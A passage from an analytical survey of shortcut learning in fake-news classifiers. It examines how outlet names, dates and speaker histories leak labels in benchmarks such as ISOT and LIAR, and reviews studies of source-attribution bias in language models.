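On one reading, the half-point loss shows that the model didn't depend much on the name, so a researcher can delete it and trust the rest of the benchmark. *FakeSwarm* (2023) treats the corpus this way. It notes that articles beginning with Reuters were always real, removes the source information, and calls the result "as objective and unbiased as possible". It also says that the subject labels don't help to separate the classes, although those labels separate them perfectly.

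A model that still scores 0.9886 after the name is removed doesn't need the name, but the cues it uses instead aren't necessarily evidence of truth. Judging an article's truth from its text alone is hard, so if the name had been the main flaw in an otherwise sound test, removing it should have lowered the score much further. A fall to 0.70 would have been better evidence than a fall to 0.9886 that the cleaned corpus is a sound test.

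Verma draws the opposite conclusion and argues that the shortcut is the agency's style of writing rather than its name. On this view, the small drop in accuracy from removing the name is worse for the benchmark than a large drop would have been, because a researcher can delete a name with one line of code but can't remove the style without destroying the articles.

The ablation alone doesn't prove this, because some of the remaining words may be connected with reliable reporting. Matt H., for instance, attributes the frequency of "said" to Reuters's greater use of direct quotations. Deleting words can't show whether "said" helps because it is a sign of careful reporting or because it identifies Reuters articles.

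Evidence from outside the corpus favours Verma's view. Models trained on the cleaned articles ranked the political statements in LIAR barely better than chance, and Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) found in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* that a BERT model with an F1 of 0.999 on ISOT did far worse on other news corpora. In ISOT, knowing the outlet reveals the label, and the text without the name still identifies the outlet almost every time. The same half-point loss would be reassuring in a corpus where every outlet had published both true and false stories, because identifying the outlet would not reveal the label.

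## Tests on unfamiliar topics, outlets and corpora

A classifier can score well on ISOT by recognising Reuters rather than true stories, so researchers need test articles whose outlet predicts the label less well. The table lists five ways to get them, starting with the one that least changes the link between outlet and label.

| Test articles | Outlets | Does the outlet still reveal the label? |
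|---|---|---|
| Later articles | Same as in training | Yes |
| New topics in ISOT | Reuters for real articles, perhaps some new sites for fake ones | Yes, for real articles |
| New outlets | None from training | Only if the outlet resembles one from training |
| Another corpus | Mostly new | As above, and the labels may follow other rules |
| Edited articles | One outlet for both labels | No |

### Later articles from the same outlets

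Verma sorted the cleaned ISOT articles by date, trained on the oldest 70%, used the next 10% to choose between models and tested on the newest 20%. The split excludes periods with articles from only one class. The linear model is a passive-aggressive classifier, which changes its weights only when it gets a training article wrong or barely right. Its average precision fell only from 0.9995 on the random split to 0.9964 on the newest articles, and DistilBERT's fell from 1.0000 to 0.9999. Verma concludes that house style hardly changed in 2016 and 2017, so a chronological split doesn't expose the shortcut.

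A result from Thibault and colleagues seems to contradict this. They gave a random forest only each article's date, counted in days from the first date in the corpus, and it predicted the ISOT labels with a macro-F1 of 0.877. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for fake and real articles, and guessing would score about 0.5. They warn that a classifier trained on such data may learn the events of a period rather than anything about truth.

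The explanation is that the two classes are spread differently over time. The date alone identifies the 2,926 fake articles that fall outside the real articles' date range. Within the period that both classes cover, Verma's counts imply that about half of the articles in the first four fifths are fake, but only 11% of those in the last fifth, so labelling everything in that last fifth real would be right 89% of the time. A random forest can learn such differences if its training and test articles come from the same weeks.

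In a chronological split, every test date is later than every training date, so a random forest trained only on dates would send all the test articles down the same branches and give them the same label. The date therefore can't separate the classes in Verma's test, and the models there didn't receive it as an input. Dates predict the labels in ISOT, but the text classifiers reach their high scores without them.

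Results on NELA-GT, a series of large news collections with publisher labels, are less consistent. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019. Accuracy did not clearly decline as the time gap grew. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on the 2019 collection, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.787 on held-out articles from that collection to 0.613 on the 2020 one. But the number of sources had also grown from 261 to 519, and the share of fake articles in their selection from 22% to 52%, so the drop may have little to do with time.

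### Unfamiliar topics

For a harder test, Verma used ISOT's subject labels to give the training and test sets different topics. Verma trained the models on Reuters stories labelled "politicsNews" and fake articles labelled "News", "politics" and "left-news", then tested them on Reuters stories labelled "worldnews" and fake articles labelled "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". All the real test articles still come from Reuters, so a classifier that had learned only the agency's style should do well. The fake test articles may come partly from different sites than the training ones, because the labels seem to reflect the publication as well as the topic.

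| Model | Test articles | Average precision | ROC-AUC | F1 | F1 at the best cutoff | F1 with 46% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9905 | 0.9918 | 0.9905 |
| Linear | Later | 0.9964 | 0.9993 | 0.9774 | 0.9809 | 0.9914 |
| Linear | New topics | 0.9475 | 0.9872 | 0.8067 | 0.8887 | 0.9427 |
| DistilBERT | Random | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |
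| DistilBERT | Later | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 0.9922 | 0.9946 | 0.9985 |
| DistilBERT | New topics | 0.8711 | 0.9654 | 0.2592 | 0.8023 | 0.6886 |

The class proportions also differ. About 60% of the training articles are fake, but only 12% of the test articles are, and this alone lowers F1. Precision depends on the share of fake articles π, the recall r, and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of real articles that the classifier labels fake:

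precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On the new topics, the linear model had a recall of 0.950 and a precision of 0.701, which implies a false-positive rate of 5.5%. If 46% of the articles were fake, as in the random split, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.937 and an F1 of 0.943. Verma also measured F1 at that share by keeping all the fake test articles and randomly drawing just enough real ones to make up the other 54%. The average F1 over 20 draws was 0.9427.

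Under this correction, the scarcity of fake articles accounts for 13.6 of the 18.4 points of F1 that the linear model lost, and worse classification accounts for the other 4.8. The model's false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 5.5%, and its recall fell from 0.988 to 0.950.

Verma also wrongly treats average precision as unaffected by changes in class proportions. In the earlier example of ten ranked articles, four of them fake, average precision was 0.85. If each real article were replaced by ten real articles at the same place in the ranking, average precision would fall to 0.60, although the classifier would be just as good at ranking fake articles above real ones. ROC-AUC would stay at 0.875.

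Some of the fall in average precision on the new topics therefore comes from the lower share of fake articles. ROC-AUC fell less, from 0.9995 to 0.9872 for the linear model and from 1.0000 to 0.9654 for DistilBERT. This means the chance that a random fake article ranks below a random real one rose from 0.05% to 1.3% for the linear model, and from almost zero to 3.5% for DistilBERT. Both models got worse at telling the classes apart, but by much less than their F1 scores suggest.

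DistilBERT's F1 of 0.26 is hardly better than the 0.21 from labelling every article fake. Its precision of 0.149 and recall of 0.999 imply that it labelled about 77% of the Reuters world stories fake. Correcting the class proportions raises its F1 only to 0.69. A better cutoff would raise the uncorrected F1 to 0.80, but finding that cutoff requires labelled articles on the new topics.

This failure did not show in the validation score. DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on the validation articles, which covered the same topics as the training articles. Verma repeated the test with five random seeds, and the test F1 averaged 0.26 while the validation F1 stayed at 0.9999.

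Verma interprets the result to mean that a more powerful model fits the publisher's signature more closely, so its performance drops more when that signature stops being predictive. But Reuters' signature stayed the same in this test, and a model that relied on the agency's style alone would not have rejected three quarters of its world coverage. DistilBERT more likely learned a narrower category, such as Reuters stories about American politics, and treated everything else as fake.

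The evidence on model size is also mixed. On the new topics, logistic regression's average precision (0.9018) was closer to DistilBERT's (0.8711) than to the other linear model's (0.9475). With corrected proportions, however, logistic regression's F1 was 0.91, far above DistilBERT's. DistilBERT was the only transformer in the comparison, and Verma trained it for two epochs without tuning its settings.

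### Unfamiliar outlets

Classifiers can perform nearly as well on new topics when the outlets stay the same. *Capturing the Style of Fake News* (Przybyła, 2020) tested the effects of new topics and new outlets on one corpus of 103,219 web pages. About half came from 18 news outlets that Americans generally trusted, according to a Pew Research Center survey. The rest came from 205 sites on a PolitiFact list of fake news websites, and each page took the label of its site. Przybyła ran five-fold cross-validation with random folds, then with folds that shared no topics, and finally with folds that shared no sites.

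| Model | Random folds | New topics | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.708 |
| BERT | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.796 |
| Style features with logistic regression | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.810 |
| Sentence-by-sentence neural network | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.825 |

Unfamiliar topics lowered accuracy by about one point at most, while unfamiliar sites lowered it by 28 points for the word-count model and 20 points for BERT, so both had relied heavily on recognising sites. The ranking of the models also nearly reversed, with the two that did best on random folds doing worst on new sites.

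The last two models in the table are Przybyła's own designs. The style model uses features such as sentence length, part-of-speech sequences, and how often an article uses words from categories in a psychological dictionary, but it receives no individual words. The neural network scores each sentence separately and averages the scores, so a single mention of the source's name has limited influence. Even the style model lost 12 points on new sites. Przybyła suggests it may have learned the styles of individual sites, or leftover website text such as invitations to share an article.

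Only 18 outlets supply the credible articles, so each fold contains three or four of these outlets, and the results may depend on which ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of variation by randomly dividing the outlets in NELA-GT-2018 into training, validation and test sets, balancing the two classes, and repeating the whole procedure five times. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

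| Model | Input | Random split | New outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Headline | 77.45 | 67.18 (4.13) |
| RoBERTa | Headline | 85.22 | 70.40 (4.28) |
| RoBERTa | Headline and article | 96.94 | 80.36 (11.91) |

With the full article, RoBERTa lost nearly 17 points on average. It was over 90% accurate in its best run and under 60% in its worst. A single source-disjoint split is therefore a poor basis for comparing models, because the choice of outlets can affect accuracy more than the choice of model.

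A control experiment shows how much of the random-split score a model could get just by recognising outlets. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the reliability labels among the outlets, so that the labels no longer reflected reliability, and retrained the models on a random split of the articles. RoBERTa still reached 95.04% with the full article, only two points less than with the correct labels. With headlines alone it reached 74.37%, about 11 points less. A score of 97% on a random split is therefore no evidence that the model uses signs of reliability, although the experiment doesn't prove that RoBERTa ignores them when the labels are correct.

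Zhou and colleagues also examined why some new outlets were easier than others. For each outlet s, they measured the distance to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label and divided it by the distance to the nearest one with the same label:

similarity(s) = min dist(s, opposite label) / min dist(s, same label)

A high value means that the outlet resembles a training outlet in its own class more than it resembles any in the other class. On one distance measure, the ten outlets that RoBERTa classified best averaged 11.59, and the ten it classified worst averaged 5.79. Three other measures showed the same pattern. This suggests that a new outlet is easy to classify if it resembles a familiar one with the same label.

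But this evidence is partly circular. The distances come from RoBERTa's own representation of the articles, which training had shaped to separate reliable articles from unreliable ones. An outlet that the model classifies correctly will tend to lie close to others of its class in that representation, whatever the reason the model classifies it correctly.

Pooling an outlet's articles helped in some cases. When Zhou and colleagues gave each new outlet the label RoBERTa had predicted for most of its articles, they labeled 85% of outlets correctly using full articles and 88% using headlines. Always guessing the more common label would have given 69%. Accuracy was lower for outlets with fewer than 100 articles, which is a problem because new sites have published little. RoBERTa also made many errors on outlets with over 1,000 articles, so more text from the same outlet doesn't always help.

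*Yesterday's News* (2024) refines the design of these splits. It uses the NELA collections from 2017 to 2022 and identifies 488 publishers. It also corrects many wrong attributions and removes articles that appeared on more than one site. Removing these duplicates matters especially for agency stories, because the same Reuters text could otherwise appear in the training set under one outlet and in the test set under another.

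*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) splits its data by political leaning as well as by source. The mainstream news in the training set comes from left-leaning outlets, while that in the validation and test sets comes from right-leaning ones. This can reveal whether a classifier has learned to treat the political leaning of reliable outlets as a sign of reliability. A split by source alone might miss this if outlets of every leaning appeared in both the training and test sets.

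### Other corpora

Testing on a different corpus usually changes the outlets, topics and labelling method together. Kishi and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on each of four corpora and tested each model on three of them. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on | Kaggle competition | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
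| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The model trained on ISOT had the best score on its own corpus and the worst on the others. Its scores elsewhere are what one would expect from a program that gives the same answer every time. If that answer is right for a share a of the articles, the F1 for the chosen class is 2a/(1 + a) and the F1 for the other is 0, so

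macro-F1 = a / (1 + a)

On the Kaggle competition corpus, the model's accuracy was 0.548, and the formula gives exactly the macro-F1 that Kishi and colleagues report, 0.354. On FakeNewsNet, its accuracy was 0.285, and the formula gives a macro-F1 of 0.222, close to the reported 0.224. Fake articles are a minority in FakeNewsNet, so an accuracy this low means the model labelled almost everything fake. A classifier that had learned to recognise Reuters and call everything else fake would do the same.

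FakeNewsNet also differs from ISOT in topic, since most of its articles are about entertainment. The Kaggle corpus is closer to ISOT because it is mostly political news, but its official test set looks unreliable. No model in the study exceeded 0.71 on it, including models trained with other methods and two language models not trained on these corpora. Even the model trained on the Kaggle corpus reached only 0.631.

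Kishi and colleagues attribute that low score to the official split, which they think reduces leakage. *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2022) reports an average accuracy of 0.90 from cross-validation on the competition's training articles. But faulty labels in the test set could explain the gap just as well as reduced leakage. If the labels are faulty, the scores in that column are weak evidence of how well any of the models would transfer.

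Hoy and Koulouri ran their own transfer test with 30 combinations of features and models. The models trained on ISOT had an average accuracy of 0.95 on held-out ISOT articles and 0.52 on three other corpora of political news. One of these was the Kaggle competition corpus, whose labels they seem to have reversed. The words that most strongly indicated a fake article in that corpus included "Mr", "Ms" and "York", which suggest the New York Times, and models trained on it scored 0.36 on the other corpora, well below chance. The average of 0.52 is therefore doubtful, although it agrees in direction with the results on FakeNewsNet.

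The model trained on NELA-GT-2019 scored higher on ISOT (0.961) than on held-out articles from its own collection (0.787). It had learned from hundreds of thousands of articles, and ISOT may be easy for it because that corpus contains only articles from a professional agency and from notoriously unreliable sites. Even the model trained on the Kaggle corpus scored 0.816 on ISOT. A high score on ISOT is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle more typical news, even if the model never trained on ISOT.

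Adding the NELA articles to the ISOT training data raised the score on the Kaggle test set from 0.354 to 0.704 and on FakeNewsNet from 0.224 to 0.589. Training on NELA alone gave 0.671 and 0.600, so ISOT contributed little. LLaMA 3.1, a fairly small language model from 2024, did about as well without training on any of these datasets (0.667 and 0.604).

Verma trained models on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on a less similar corpus, 1,267 political statements from LIAR. Statements that PolitiFact had rated "barely true" or worse counted as fake and made up 43.6% of the test set. ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which is correct for 56.35% of the statements.

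Verma calls this the decisive test, but it changes too much at once. A LIAR statement has about 18 words, while a cleaned ISOT article has 415. LIAR statements are claims by politicians and other public figures, with no headline, dateline or reporting around them. Verma checked that every statement contains at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, which rules out empty inputs but not a mismatch in genre. Even a classifier that had learned reliable signs of careful reporting would find few of them in a single sentence.

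LIAR is hard for other systems as well. Thibault and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of its statements may be impossible to assess, even with a web search. In their tests without web search, GPT-4, a far larger model than DistilBERT, got an F1 of only 0.507, though they grouped PolitiFact's ratings differently. A score near chance on LIAR therefore doesn't show that the ISOT models failed because of a source shortcut. The sharp drop on FakeNewsNet is better evidence, since that corpus, like ISOT, consists of whole articles.

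### The same outlet with altered facts

All of these tests still compare articles from different outlets. For *SoK*, the Princeton survey, Xiao and Mayer removed the link between outlet and label by including both true and false text from each outlet. They tested the neural network from their ISOT replication. In May 2023 they took excerpts of 100 to 300 words from 100 Reuters articles and 100 New York Times articles on politics, economics, science and entertainment. In half of each set, they changed names, negated verbs and altered statistics, but kept the tone and house style.

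| Articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reuters, all unedited | 0.727 |
| Reuters, half edited | 0.507 |
| New York Times, all unedited | 0.673 |
| New York Times, half edited | 0.492 |

An accuracy of one half is what a classifier would score if the edits had no effect on it. If it labels a share q of the articles real whether or not they contain false statements, it is right about q of the unedited half and 1 − q of the edited half:

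accuracy = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

With only 100 articles in each set, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the results don't rule out a slight sensitivity to the changes.

Xiao and Mayer also conclude that house style strongly affects the network's decisions, but they base this on error rates that are inconsistent with the accuracies. They write that the network called all true Reuters articles false, yet the unedited Reuters set contains only true articles, and the network classified about 73% of them correctly. The accuracies alone don't show a clear difference between the two outlets, since the gap between 0.727 and 0.673 could be due to chance in samples of this size.

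The network labelled about two thirds of the unedited New York Times articles real, although ISOT contains no real articles from that newspaper. By contrast, the BERT model of Kishi and colleagues labelled almost everything in FakeNewsNet fake. The network may have learned features that Reuters shares with other professional news writing, so what a classifier learns from ISOT probably depends on the model and its training as well as on the data.

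A careful human reader could also fail the test with edited articles, because a wrong number in a well-written story looks the same as a right one. The result is therefore good evidence that a classifier can score high on ISOT without checking facts, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the outlet or on sound but indirect signs of reliability.

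## When an outlet's name is evidence of truth

An outlet's reputation is one indirect sign of reliability. People often believe a report because they know who published it, and a classifier that uses the outlet's name could be doing something similar. The argument in its defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some outlets publish fewer falsehoods than others.
2. The name in an article shows which outlet published it.
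3. A reliable outlet's name therefore raises the probability that the article is true.

The first premise is hard to deny. Sitaula, Mohan and colleagues (2019) analysed public fake news data in *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* and found that information about sources and authors can be a strong indicator of credibility. The second premise is weaker, because a name in the text is only a claim about who published it.

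### How much the name should count

In an invented example, a news app shows 1,000 articles. Of these, 200 come from an agency that gets 3% of its stories wrong, and the other 800 come from a mix of sites that get 25% wrong.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agency's name | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| Without it | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| All articles | 794 | 206 | 1,000 |

Before looking at the name, the odds that an article is true are 794 to 206, or 3.85. The name occurs in 24.4% of the true articles and 2.9% of the false ones, so it is 8.39 times as common among true articles. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers:

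odds(true | name) = odds(true) × p(name | true) / p(name | false) = 3.85 × 8.39 = 32.3

Odds of 32.3 are a probability of 97%, up from 79% for an article picked at random. The argument's conclusion therefore holds in this example, but the name should get much less weight than it does in ISOT. The table compares the two weights, using the same log-ratios as naive Bayes and treating ISOT's "real" label as if it meant "true".

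| | News app | ISOT |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio if the name is present | 2.13 | 7.82 |
| Log-ratio if it is absent | −0.25 | −4.84 |
| Share true with the name | 97% | 99.96% |
| Share true without the name | 75% | 0.7% |

The biggest difference is in the articles without the name. In the app, three quarters of them are true, and the missing name is only slight evidence against them. A classifier trained on ISOT would reject nearly all of them if it relied on the name. Reuters' reputation can justify some trust in its articles without justifying distrust of everyone else's.

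### Forged names, false stories and new sites

One objection is that anyone can type "(Reuters)". If f of the app's 200 false articles from other sites carried a forged agency name, the share of true articles among those with the name would be 194 / (200 + f). That share would be 92% with ten forgeries and about 79% with 44. Since 79% is also the share for the whole app, the name would then no longer help readers judge whether an article is true. With more than 44 forgeries, the name would be evidence that an article is false.

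Forgery is rare in ISOT, where only about nine fake articles contain the tag. But the people who wrote ISOT's fake articles in 2016 and 2017 had no ISOT classifier to fool, and such writers would have a reason to forge the tag once platforms used one. Taking the outlet from the web address or another verified record would repair the second premise, but the name in the text would then no longer serve as evidence.

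Another objection is that an outlet's reputation doesn't tell us which of its stories are false. In the app, all 200 agency stories get the same probability, so a rule based on the name finds none of the six false ones. The Princeton test with altered Reuters articles showed the same weakness.

Average accuracy can still help fact-checkers decide what to check first. A fact-checker who picks articles at random would find one false story in every four from the other sites and one in every 33 from the agency. This is a sound use of reputation as long as nobody treats the unchecked stories as verified. A false agency story may also do more harm than one on an obscure site, because newspapers and broadcasters republish it.

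New sites have no record at all. A rating system could start them at the average for unknown sites and adjust the estimate as fact-checkers read their articles. For example, it could treat the average of 75% as if it came from eight checked articles, six of them true:

estimated share true = (6 + true articles found) / (8 + articles checked)

If someone checked 20 articles and found them all true, the estimate would be 26/28, or 93%. This answers the objection in principle, but someone has to check the 20 articles, and publisher labels are meant to save that work. Sitaula and colleagues suggest also using whether an article's authors have previously been associated with fake news. That helps only if the authors have written elsewhere under the same names.

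### Three hard cases

The next table compares a careful reader with a simple rule that labels an article real if it contains the word "Reuters".

| Article | Rule | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| False story with a forged Reuters dateline | Real | Looks for it on Reuters' own site and, if it isn't there, doubts it |
| Accurate story on a site with a poor rating | Fake | Finds the same facts elsewhere and accepts it |
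| Blog post that quotes Reuters | Real | Checks the quotation, then judges the blog's own claims separately |

The second case comes from Zhou and colleagues. In September 2018, the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, reported that the former Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, scores the newspaper "Low" for factual reporting, so the article has the label "unreliable" in the NELA data. Zhou and colleagues judged the article reliable and found very similar content from the BBC and The Week UK on the same day. A rule based on outlet ratings would reject the article too. A reader who knew the rating might look for a second source, but would believe the story after finding one.

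A stricter rule that requires "(Reuters)" in brackets would probably label the blog post fake, unless the blogger had copied the dateline. Neither answer is reliable, because the post may quote an accurate report and then draw a false conclusion from it, and the agency's record for accuracy covers only the quoted part.

### Rating an outlet and checking an article

Tests of the argument are also circular if the labels were assigned by outlet, as they were in ISOT. The first premise could still be true, but testing it requires articles that someone has checked individually.

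Rating an outlet and checking an article are different tasks. In the first, each example is an outlet and the label describes its record. Zhou and colleagues mention work by Baly and others (2018) on predicting the reliability of whole news sites. A model for this task can legitimately use everything known about an outlet, though it should be tested on outlets that were not in its training data. In the second task, each example is an article and the label records whether its contents are true. Corpora such as ISOT label articles by their outlet's record, but researchers report the scores as if they measured how well a model checks articles.

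In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) measured how well a model trained on outlet labels performs on individually checked articles. They trained a linear classifier on word frequencies in articles from eight publishers, divided into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Its F1 was 0.96 on the development data and 0.75 on test articles from other websites.

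Torabi Asr and Taboada then applied the classifier to articles that had been labeled individually. Of 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election that BuzzFeed had checked, 1,090 were mostly true and only 64 mostly false. The classifier's most frequent answer was "hoax" in every category, including the mostly true articles. It called a larger share of the mostly true articles than of the mostly false ones "trusted", but the difference was negligible. It did better on 145 articles on many topics from the fact-checking site Snopes. Its answers had a statistically significant correlation with the correct labels in every test set, but Torabi Asr and Taboada concluded that reputation-based classification is not enough to judge most articles.

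The experiment is a fair test of what a classifier learns from outlet labels, but a weaker test of the argument from reputation, because the classifier relied on the outlets' wording and had no data on their records. A direct test would compare the share of false articles at each outlet, using articles that fact-checkers had picked at random.

Labels for individual articles have problems too. Torabi Asr and Taboada collected pages that Snopes links to in discussing a claim, and examined 312 of them by hand. Only 145 supported the claim, while most of the others gave background or were irrelevant. The first two annotators disagreed on about half of the pages. Zhou and colleagues also found an article in FakeNewsNet labeled "unreliable" that just collects celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York, with the tweets attached.

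### Speaker history in LIAR

The LIAR dataset has a feature that resembles an outlet's reputation. Each political statement comes with counts of how often PolitiFact has given its speaker each of five ratings, from "pants on fire" to "mostly true". The sixth rating, "true", has no count. In *Explainable Stacked Ensemble Learning for Fake News Detection using Text and Metadata*, Parves and Shill (2026) merged the six ratings into "fake" and "real" and trained one classifier on the text, one on the speaker's history and other details, and one that combined the two. They found that the speaker's history was the most important information in their model.

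| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement text (BERT) | 0.631 | 0.620 |
| Speaker history and other details | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| Both | 0.751 | 0.748 |

A credibility score derived from the speaker's history had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.69, more than twice that of any other feature. The next highest were the number of "barely true" ratings and the share of false statements.

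However, the counts include the statement the model is supposed to judge. Wang (2017), who introduced LIAR in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, says so and tells researchers to subtract it. Parves and Shill don't mention doing this. If they didn't subtract it, their model's input included part of the answer.

The leak is largest for speakers with a single statement, because their counts give away its rating. If PolitiFact rated the statement "false", the counts are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and if it was rated "true", they are all zero. For a politician with hundreds of ratings, one more makes little difference.

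Subtraction fixes the problem for speakers with one statement but leaves a subtler leak for speakers with several. Suppose a speaker has five statements rated "false" and three rated "true". After subtraction, the count for "false" is 4 in the rows for the false statements and 5 in the rows for the true ones. A model that recognises the speaker from the party, state and job title could learn that a count of 5 means "true". Counting only ratings published before the statement would avoid both leaks.

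Earlier results also suggest that the leak matters. With six possible ratings, Wang's neural network was 27.0% accurate on text alone and 24.1% accurate with the speaker's history added. *To trust a LIAR* (Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues, 2021) reports 44.6% accuracy from the history alone, compared with 27% to 28% from the text. It describes the counts as each speaker's totals and doesn't mention subtracting the current statement either. Its models differ from Wang's, so the leak may not explain the whole gap, but the 44.6% result needs to be repeated with counts that exclude the statement being rated.

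Even clean counts would be an imperfect record. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) points out that PolitiFact may check a speaker's controversial false statements and ignore many uncontroversial true ones. New social media accounts and new websites have no history.

Mifsud and colleagues also tested the model that knew only a speaker's history on true statements from speakers with a bad record and false statements from speakers with a good one. It gave the correct rating to 2 of the 225 statements in their results table. It called all 36 statements rated "true" or "mostly true" false, and 182 of the 188 rated "pants on fire", "false" or "barely true" mostly true. The result shows that the model labels speakers rather than statements. It doesn't show how often a rule based on reputation fails in practice, because any such rule would fail on statements picked in this way.

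Adding the text made little difference. When Mifsud and colleagues shuffled the statements among the training examples but left the histories in place, the accuracy of their combined models fell by only one to four points. One of the models also gave the same rating to the claim that a quarter of homeless people are veterans and to its negation.

### Language models and the stated source

A language model can classify articles from a prompt, without training on a corpus like ISOT. It may still have learned from its pretraining data to treat some outlets as more credible than others. Researchers test for this by changing only a text's stated source.

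In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a language model or a person, sometimes with a nationality. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. All four models agreed less when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". Ratings from DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, dropped the most, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

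In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The argument from reputation can't justify this drop, because a nationality isn't a record of accuracy. But the study measured agreement with opinions and used no news outlets, so it doesn't show how a model would treat the name Reuters.

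*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and larger models generally had stronger preferences. In a second test, the models chose among articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets on each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlet names noticeably changed their choices. Telling them not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

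If two stories make the same claims, they are either both true or both false, so the outlet can't make one more accurate than the other. When reports conflict, however, a reader who can't check them has good reason to consider the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied that situation with 13 models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Both versions were equally plausible. The preference score is the change in the model's probability for version A when the sources are added:

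preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

If the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.7 when version A came from a newspaper and version B from a social media user, the score would be 0.2. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and overall they ranked government agencies first. A careful reader with no other evidence might do roughly the same.

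But the newspapers in the study were invented too, with names such as "The [place] Herald". They had no track record, so the models were responding to how the names sounded, which is easy to imitate. Repeating the information from a less credible source could also reverse the preference, although repeating a claim doesn't make it better supported. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could impersonate a trusted brand. They also found that models don't always recognise a genuine source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the account name "@apfactcheck".

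It is simpler to ask a model for its opinion of an outlet. According to Khan and colleagues, Yang and Menczer (2025) did this by having language models score sources for credibility. Such ratings don't always match what models do with information from those sources. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour for 15 pairs of source types or features in each of the 13 models, a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction.

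Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar effects when models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Twelve models chose between two items that met a request equally well, first with the original source labels and then with the labels swapped. Every model chose an item more often when it carried a preferred source's label. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of item. In ordinary searches, the preference could outweigh quality. When models chose exactly one of two items, they typically chose the worse one 68% of the time if it came from a preferred source and the better one came from a disfavoured source, compared with 2% of the time if the sources were reversed.

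Song and colleagues also showed that training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of shop names and trained three models on 5,000 choices between a better and a worse product. One name in each pair was attached to the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the choices. The models then had to choose between two equally good products.

| How often the name went with the better product in training | How often the models chose it afterwards |
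|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

This experiment is the closest parallel to ISOT, although it involves shopping rather than news. The training labels depended only on how well a product met the request, yet the models also learned to use the name. In ISOT, the agency's name agrees with the label in 99.6% of articles, compared with 80% in the shopping experiment.

The preference also depended on what other information the models had. If a customer asked for a certain price and the product descriptions didn't give one, some models treated a preferred shop as cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions made all five models tested choose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. A model judging news might similarly rely most on the outlet when it has no way to check the story.

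## How to find a source-name shortcut

A researcher who suspects a source-name shortcut needs to check both whether an outlet's name predicts the label in the data and whether a trained model uses the name. A name can predict the label without the model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked at pairs in the inference dataset MNLI where the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The odds that such a pair is a contradiction are ten times as high as for other pairs, yet neither of the two language models they trained on MNLI relied on the pattern.

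According to the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, some detection methods only show experts what a model relies on and let them decide whether it is spurious.

### Checking the data

The cheapest check is to see how well a classifier does with information that shouldn't be enough. The subject labels in ISOT, which give a perfect score without any text, are an example. A similar check for single words takes four steps:

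1. List every word that occurs in at least, say, 20 training articles, keeping brackets and other punctuation.
2. For each word, find the more common label among the articles that contain it and among those that don't.
3. Use these two labels as a rule and measure its accuracy on held-out articles.
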